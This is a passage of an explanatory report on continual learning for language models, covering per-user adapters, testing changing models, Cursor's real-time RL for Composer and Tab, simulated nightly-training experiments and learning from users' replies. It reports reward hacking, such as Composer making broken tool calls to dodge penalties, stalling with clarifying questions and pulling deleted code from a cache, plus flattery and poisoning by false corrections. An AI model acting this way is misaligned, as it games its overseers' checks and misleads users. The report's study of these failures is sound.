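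A company could avoid most of these problems by giving each user a separate adapter. A malicious user would then mostly harm their own chatbot, and the company could erase what was learned from a user by deleting the adapter. Storage would be manageable, since 100 million adapters with 20 million weights each, at 40 megabytes per adapter, would take up 4 million gigabytes.

Training on each user's conversations would cost far more. In *Learning through Discernment*, a night's training for one simulated user typically took about two minutes on a chip with 24 gigabytes of memory. At two minutes per user each night, a company with 100 million users would need about 139,000 of these chips running around the clock. The model in that experiment had only 0.6 billion weights, so training adapters for a leading chatbot would take much more computing power. The company would also have to retrain the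 adapters whenever it replaced the underlying model.

One person may not provide enough feedback either. In the 60-day version of the online shop, models that learned from customers' reactions got only about two usable lessons a day. Four of the five did well for two weeks but lost most of their gains by day 60, although at least 90% of their lessons were correct.

A separate adapter also gives up the main advantage of changing the weights, which is that one person's correction can help others. For the museum's date, it would do little more than a saved note, which the user could also read and edit.

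### Testing a model that keeps changing

Companies test a checkpoint before releasing it. If the weights changed after every conversation, users would soon be talking to a model that nobody had tested. Engineers would also struggle to reproduce a reported fault unless they had saved the exact version that caused it. If each user had separate weights, companies would have millions of versions to test.

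Small losses could also add up unnoticed. If each update lowered accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, no ordinary test would detect the change, but 1,000 such updates would lower accuracy by 10 points. Comparing every new version with a fixed older one would reveal this decline but could miss a planted falsehood, as the nearly unchanged test score in Hillel and colleagues' experiment shows.

A company could hold back each change until it passed automated tests, but then the model would no longer learn in real time. Testing many changes together also takes much less computation than testing each one separately. Both are reasons to update a model in batches, every few hours or every night.

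### Is continual learning a missing ability?

Researchers and commentators disagree about how much this matters. Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" in a June 2025 essay for the podcast. He compared current chatbots to a series of saxophone students who each get one attempt. After each mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes instructions for the next one. In Patel's analogy, no student can learn to play just by reading the instructions, however good they are.

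Patel thinks written summaries lose too much of what a worker learns from practice. Claude Code, for example, would often undo an improvement because its summary of the session left out the reason for it. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily and quickly as a person does, for any white-collar work.

Two replies published with the essay were more optimistic about parts of this. A co-author of the forecast *AI 2027* gave a 50% chance by the end of 2028 and expected companies to get there gradually, by fine-tuning models weekly and later daily. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that reinforcement learning could resemble how people learn at work. Models are worse than people at judging their own success and need more examples, but Greenblatt thinks these differences are a matter of degree and already shrinking.

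In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) also questioned why companies were spending so much to train models in skills such as using a web browser or Excel. Patel argued that this approach is doomed if models will soon learn on the job as people do.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took the opposite view in a February 2026 interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. He said that broad training plus learning in the context window "may just be enough" to reach the very powerful AI that Anthropic expects. A context window of a million tokens can hold what a person would take days or weeks to read. Amodei added that users of Claude Code rarely complain that it lacks a year's experience at their company, because it can read the company's code. Patel replied that most jobs don't have a written record as complete as a codebase.

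The size of the context window also limits how much past work a model can hold at once. If a job produces 30,000 tokens of useful text each working day, a million-token window holds about 33 working days, and six months of work needs nearly 4 million tokens. Amodei considers longer windows an engineering problem. But a longer window doesn't guarantee that a model will use its experience well, because recall gets worse as the window fills.

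Anthropic is also working on continual learning, and Amodei saw a good chance of solving it within one to two years. In another interview that month, he suggested that leaving continual learning out of AI systems might be one way to keep them safe.

Whether a model's weights need to change may depend on what it has to learn. A note or a web page can supply the museum's date, so changing the weights would bring more risk than benefit. Patel's example of a video editor who spends six months learning what an audience likes is harder to handle with long context and memory, because much of that knowledge may never be written down.

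## What happens when models are trained on users' reactions within hours or overnight?

A company that updates a model every few hours or every night has some time to test each new version before users get it. The makers of Cursor, a tool for writing software, do this with their own model and report small improvements. In simulated experiments with nightly training and no such test, a few bad lessons ruined some models.

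Cursor was renamed Grok Build at the end of November 2026, as Bonifacic reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Its makers published the results below under the old name.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Cursor's model, Composer, reads and edits files and runs commands on a developer's instructions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company trains Composer on developers' reactions.

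1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current version and turns users' reactions into rewards. Most reactions arrive within an hour of a suggested edit.
2. Training adjusts all the model's weights.
3. Software tests the new version for significant regressions.
4. If the results are good, Cursor releases it and starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so users can get several new versions in a day.

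One of the tests is CursorBench, which the company built from its own engineers' coding sessions. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the median task requires changes to 181 lines of code but comes with only 390 characters of instructions. Tasks in two well-known public tests require changes to 7 to 10 lines and come with much longer instructions. In one CursorBench task, a developer briefly describes a program that reported a failure even though its later attempts had succeeded. The model has to find the cause from the code and from server logs that include unrelated warnings.

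In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the updated model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and waiting times fell by 10.3%. These gains are small. For example, if the 3.13% is a relative change, a 10% rate of dissatisfied follow-ups would fall to about 9.7%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. The first two measures also resemble the reactions that Composer was trained on. OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o had the same weakness, although kept code is better evidence of quality than a thumbs-up.

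### Two cases of reward hacking

Composer sometimes made invalid tool calls, such as a wrongly formatted request to read a file. Cursor originally discarded these examples from its training data. Composer then learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples never received a negative reward.

Suppose a success scores 1 point, a failure scores −1, and Composer has a 30% chance of succeeding. A real attempt scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, while a broken call scores 0, so Composer does better by making a broken call. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also scores −1, a real attempt is better whenever it has any chance of success.

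The other problem was that Composer could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking a clarifying question instead, because part of the reward depended on the edits it made. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward gave Composer no reason to stop asking them. Cursor noticed in its monitoring that the model was making fewer edits, and changed the reward to stabilize the rate of edits. A chatbot trained in a similar way might keep asking which museum the user means rather than give a date that could be wrong.

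Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real users creates more opportunities for reward hacking but also makes the hacking harder to hide. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, gives examples from tasks in which the model had to restore features removed from programs. In one case, the model recovered part of a deleted function from a leftover cache file. Cursor needed monitoring tools to find such tricks. In real use, by contrast, a developer who asks for code and gets only questions is likely to complain.

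This argument holds only if the reward captures what users want and users can see when something is wrong. Users of Meta's chatbot gave hearts to its goodbyes, and it learned to overuse them. A developer may keep an edit for months before discovering that it contains a security flaw.

### Cursor Tab and the need for fresh data

Cursor had already used this approach on Tab, a model that suggests the next edit as a developer types. The developer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explained the method in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.

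Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. It could give an accepted suggestion 0.75 points, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, showing a suggestion earns an average of

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

This is positive only when p is above 25%. Kalai and colleagues' penalty for wrong answers works the same way, with "I don't know" in place of "no suggestion". Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion.

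The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. If the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 250, the new one would make 790 and users would accept about 253. Rejected suggestions would fall from 750 to about 537. Tab therefore improved mainly by leaving out suggestions that people didn't want.

The training method needs reactions to what the current model does. An update changes the model's behavior, so older reactions describe the previous version. If a chatbot has stopped answering 1987 to the museum question and started answering 1968, last month's complaints about 1987 provide no information about the new mistake. Training on old reactions can also push a change past the point where it helps.

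Cursor therefore releases each version quickly and collects new reactions before the next training step. For Tab, this took between an hour and a half and two hours. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, which is at least 25 million in an hour and a half. Few products have this much data, and Jackson and colleagues found that Composer needed large batches to make progress because individual reactions are so noisy.

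Coding suits this method for several reasons. Developers can run the code and often see quickly whether it works. They also show their judgment by keeping or deleting an edit, so they don't have to press a feedback button. A computer's files and commands are fairly easy to simulate, so Composer gets most of its training before anyone uses it. Users are much harder to simulate, so their reactions add something that the earlier training lacks.

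As coding agents take on longer tasks, users may respond only every few hours. Jackson and colleagues expect this feedback to be scarcer but clearer, because users will judge a finished result rather than a single edit.

### Nightly training in a simulated shop

Sirisilp Kongsilp tested nightly training over much longer periods in *Learning through Discernment* (November 2026), with 127 simulated runs of up to a year. Each day, a small model attempted 30 tasks and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. A judge, either a program or a model, then chose which attempts to train on. Overnight, software trained an adapter on these attempts and some from recent days. The updated model handled the next day's tasks, whatever its test score.

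Most runs took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and used a model with 0.6 billion weights. The model read a request, searched 1,000 products and had 15 steps to buy something. Its score, from 0 to 100, measured how well it handled 50 requests kept out of training. The first experiment compared five ways of choosing the lessons.

| What decided which attempts became lessons | Average score on day 14 |
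|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63.2 |
| The user's verdict, read without error | 41.6 |
| The model's own judgment | 27.0 |
| The model's own judgment after reading the user's reaction | 23.1 |
| Nothing (no training) | 14.2 |

Models that judged their own work improved quickly at first, then got worse. Those that did not see users' reactions averaged 55 on day 7 and lost about half of that score over the next week. Five others, which also read users' reactions, were trained for a year. Their average score peaked at 52 around day 6 and ended at 5, with three models at 0. The one model that learned from true outcomes for a year stayed between 55 and 64 after its first two weeks.

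To test whether forgetting caused the decline, Kongsilp tried four adapter designs, including two that froze earlier adapters and added new ones. Performance declined with all four. The training examples may have been the problem, since 17% to 47% of the examples that self-judging models chose were failed attempts.

The models learned the very simple skill of buying something before they ran out of steps. Before training, they did so in only 19% of the test tasks. After two weeks of training on examples chosen by the true outcome, they did so in 99%, but the products they bought matched the requests no better than before. The models whose scores collapsed had mostly stopped buying. The skill's simplicity may explain why a handful of examples could sharply raise or lower a model's score, and it makes the results a poor guide to how models learn subtler skills.

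### Polite thanks for failed attempts

Kongsilp next had a separate small model do the judging, using the user's request and reaction but not the result. This judge stayed fixed, so the shopping model could not change how it was graded. With simulated users who reacted plainly, the shopping models averaged 39.7 on day 14, although none had learned from more than seven attempts.

The simulated users then became more realistic. They could be vague, move on without comment or give up politely. One asked for men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the model bought nothing. The user replied, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" The judge gave this reaction the highest score, 100, and the failed attempt became a training example.

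Three of the five models in this experiment learned from such thanks on the first night. By the next morning their scores were between 0 and 3, and they never recovered. The other two reached 55 and 57 by day 14.

When tested on recorded reactions, an improved judge that scored only clear verdicts misclassified 1.0% of polite complaints and farewells as successes, compared with 15.8% for the previous judge. But it counted only 59% of plain statements that the result was fine as successes, down from 70%.

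Four of the five models that learned from this judge scored 53 to 60 on day 14, close to the 63 scored by models that learned from true outcomes. The fifth fell to 0 after learning from one polite farewell on the first night. The other four models' scores then fell to between 36 and 44 on day 30 and between 9 and 22 on day 60. By then, they did no better than models that had judged themselves.

It is unclear why these models' gains faded, since nearly all their lessons were correct. They got about two lessons a day, while models that learned from true outcomes got 20 or 21. But models in the plain-user experiment got even fewer, and most of them kept their gains for two weeks. Kongsilp suggests a test that limits a model learning from true outcomes to two lessons a day. If its gains also faded, the small number of lessons would be the likely cause.

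Across 97 of the 14-day runs, models did worse when more of their lessons were failed attempts (a rank correlation of −0.81). The correlation is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces almost only failures. The first night is a fairer comparison, since all the models start at about the same level. Of the 20 models taught by the separate judges, 13 didn't learn from any failed attempts that night. Twelve of those finished at 28 or higher, and the thirteenth never received a lesson.

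The improved judge also had an advantage it would lack in real use. Kongsilp designed the simulated shoppers, and the judge's training instructions included an example almost identical to the farewell that the earlier judge had misjudged. Real users may be polite in ways that the simulation and the instructions didn't cover.

### When the user can't see the result

The last experiment used τ²-bench, a customer service test whose simulated customers Kongsilp had not designed. Gemini 3 Flash played people who wanted to change flights, orders or phone plans. The model had to make the right changes in a database that the customers couldn't see. In one conversation, a customer asked to cancel all upcoming flights. The model failed to do it, but the customer called the result perfect, and the conversation was used to train the model.

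The judge had read this customer correctly, since the customer didn't know the flights were still booked. Four out of five lessons came from failures like this. The table shows the percentage of test tasks completed before and after 30 days, averaged over three runs. The models practiced on airline and retail tasks but never on phone plans.

| Model and source of lessons | Airline | Retail | Phone plans |
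|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion weights, true outcome | 28 → 35 | 11 → 6 | 32 → 10 |
| 1.7 billion weights, customers' reactions | 25 → 2 | 11 → 3 | 33 → 8 |
| 0.6 billion weights, true outcome | 32 → 32 | 5 → 5 | 32 → 12 |
| 0.6 billion weights, customers' reactions | 35 → 35 | 5 → 5 | 31 → 17 |

Changes of less than about 10 points could be due to chance. The larger model's score on airline tasks fell by far more than that, but only when it was trained on customers' reactions.

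All six models that learned from true outcomes still got worse at phone-plan tasks. Their training was mostly on airline tasks, where the models succeeded most often and which supplied about three quarters of the successful attempts. This imbalance may explain the decline, but the experiment had no untrained models for comparison, and three runs per condition are too few to establish the cause.

Larger models might judge their own work better or take more than one night of bad training to collapse. Real users might also be less polite than the simulated ones. But even a larger model can't learn from a customer's reaction that the flights are still booked, because the customer doesn't know.

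### Learning from the next message

Choosing whole attempts as training examples leaves out most of what users say. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the wording of the user's next message. A model can usually improve an answer once it has read the user's complaint, and their method relies on this.

In the museum example, the chatbot writes "The museum opened in 1987" and the user replies, "No, it was 1978." Software calculates the probability of each token in the original answer twice, once normally and once with the user's reply added to the prompt. It then compares the two:

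advantage of a token = ln(probability with the reply / probability without it).

If the reply lowers the probability of 1987 from 0.6 to 0.05, that token's advantage is ln(0.05/0.6), or −2.48. The words "The museum opened in" are about as likely as before, so their advantages are close to zero. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the reply toward its probabilities with the reply. Researchers call this self-distillation because the model with the reply acts as a teacher for the same model without it.

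This method is much better at locating mistakes than standard RLHF, which gives the whole answer one score. Irrelevant replies also have little effect. If a user asks for an email and then asks for 27 × 4, the second message barely changes the probabilities of the words in the email. But a false correction affects training in the same way as a true one. If the user insists on 1968 and the model accepts it, training makes 1968 more likely. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method alone cannot distinguish harmless feedback from an attempt to manipulate the model.

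The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on about 14,000 conversations from WildChat. One set came from a collection, about 3% of WildChat, chosen for its useful feedback, and the other was a random sample.

| Test | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
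| Mathematics and coding (ArenaHard-v2) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard-v2) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The selected conversations produced modest gains on every test, while the random ones made little difference. None of the tests measured whether the model learned the facts users had corrected.

The researchers also updated models during conversations with simulated users. After 50 exchanges with a user who liked short, casual answers, a judge preferred the updated model's answers to the original's more than 85% of the time. When the researchers reversed the user's taste after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted.

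Cursor used a similar technique to train Composer 2.5, but with hints in place of users' replies. For example, if the model called a tool that didn't exist, the hint listed the available tools. Training then changed the model's behavior only at that point in the session. A long session can contain hundreds of tool calls, so one mistake would barely affect a score for the whole session. Hints also let the company decide what the model should learn, which it couldn't do if every user's reply went straight into training.

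### Rewrites, user profiles and selective updates

Meta's researchers tried two other ways to learn from WildChat in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025). In 26.5% of user messages, the user tried a request again and included feedback on the previous answer. In the first method, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rewrote the answer using this feedback, and the researchers used DPO to train the model to prefer the rewrite. The second method doesn't need this feedback. The model wrote 64 answers to a request, and a reward model scored them using a profile of the user based on past conversations. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers then formed a training pair.

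The table compares each method with a version that lacked the information from the user. In the first test, an LLM judge predicted whether a particular user would prefer the model's answer to the original ChatGPT answer. AlpacaEval 2.0 contains general requests that are not tied to a particular user. The figures are the percentages of comparisons the model won.

| Training | Judged for a particular user | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
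|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 20.9 |
| New answers without the feedback | 46.3 | 34.7 |
| Rewrites based on the feedback | 52.0 | 35.2 |
| Reward model without a profile | 47.9 | 77.0 |
| Reward model with the user's profile | 51.3 | 77.9 |

The general reward model accounts for nearly all of the large improvement that brought the AlpacaEval 2.0 score to 77.9. Information from users added less than one point on that benchmark, and between 3 and 6 points when the judge considered a particular user. These methods seem better at learning what individuals like than at improving answers for everyone.

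The rewrites improved the results for particular users by 23.4 points when reward models had removed poor examples, but by only 2.5 points without that filtering. Training on conversations from 1,268 people also worked better than training on the same amount of data from ten.

In a separate experiment, simulated users pointed out which step of a mathematical solution looked wrong but did not correct it. Training on the resulting rewrites raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. The researchers did not compare these rewrites with ones made without the hint, so some of the gain may have come from practice alone.

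In August 2026, Li and colleagues reported results for their two separate adapters, one for general corrections and one for optional requests. The first learns by self-distillation, with a penalty for other changes in behavior. The second takes the first one's answer as input and determines whether an optional improvement would suit the request. It usually leaves the answer unchanged.

On MemoryBench, which uses simulated feedback, the method raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9, compared with 49.6 for self-distillation on the whole message. For a second model, with 14 billion weights, the average rose from 49.8 to 53.2, but only to 50.7 when the software sorted the feedback without seeing the original request. The request matters because a remark such as "make it shorter" may be a correction if the user had set a word limit, and a matter of taste otherwise.

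Real feedback was much harder to use than simulated feedback. An AI annotator found relevant, specific and usable feedback in 97.0% of the simulated tasks but only 50.4% of the tasks from real users. Qwen3-8B classified only 19.4% of the separate points in real feedback as general corrections, 42.9% as optional requests and the rest as unusable. After training on real feedback, the 14-billion-weight model's win rate on new questions from real users rose by only about one percentage point.

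### Old conversations and live use

In all three studies, the results from real conversations come from logged data. WildChat's users were reacting to answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, not to the models later trained on their reactions. Meta's researchers replaced those answers with new ones from Llama but kept the users' messages, so some complaints may have described mistakes that the new answers did not contain.

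Of the three, Li and colleagues came closest to Cursor's repeated cycle, in a test with simulated users. They trained a model on one batch of feedback, let it answer new requests, and trained it again on the reactions. Its score rose both times, but two rounds are too few to reveal a decline like the one that took weeks to appear in the simulated shop. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes a similar loop, in which a model learns from written feedback such as error messages and is then deployed again.

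| Setting | Signal | Could the user see the result? | Protection against bad updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer | Real developers' reactions to its work | Usually, by running the code | Tests before each release, and monitoring |
| Tab | Accepted and rejected suggestions | They saw the suggestion, but hidden faults could remain | An A/B comparison is possible, but the post describes no test before each update |
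| Simulated shop | Shoppers' replies | Yes | A judge that skipped unclear replies |
| Simulated customer service | Customers' closing messages | No | The same judge |
| Self-distillation | The next message in logged chats | It depended on the request | Selection of conversations with useful feedback |
| Meta's two methods | Feedback and user profiles from logged chats | It depended on the request | Filtering by reward models |
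| Selective updates | Separate points within each comment | It depended on the request | Sorting, and a penalty for unrelated changes |

Most of these protections check the lessons before training. Cursor also tests the model afterward, which could have allowed the shopping models that collapsed on the first night to be restored. Their scores had fallen to 3 or less by the next morning, so going back to the previous adapter would have lost only one night's learning. A fixed set of tasks with known answers would also have revealed the slower decline.
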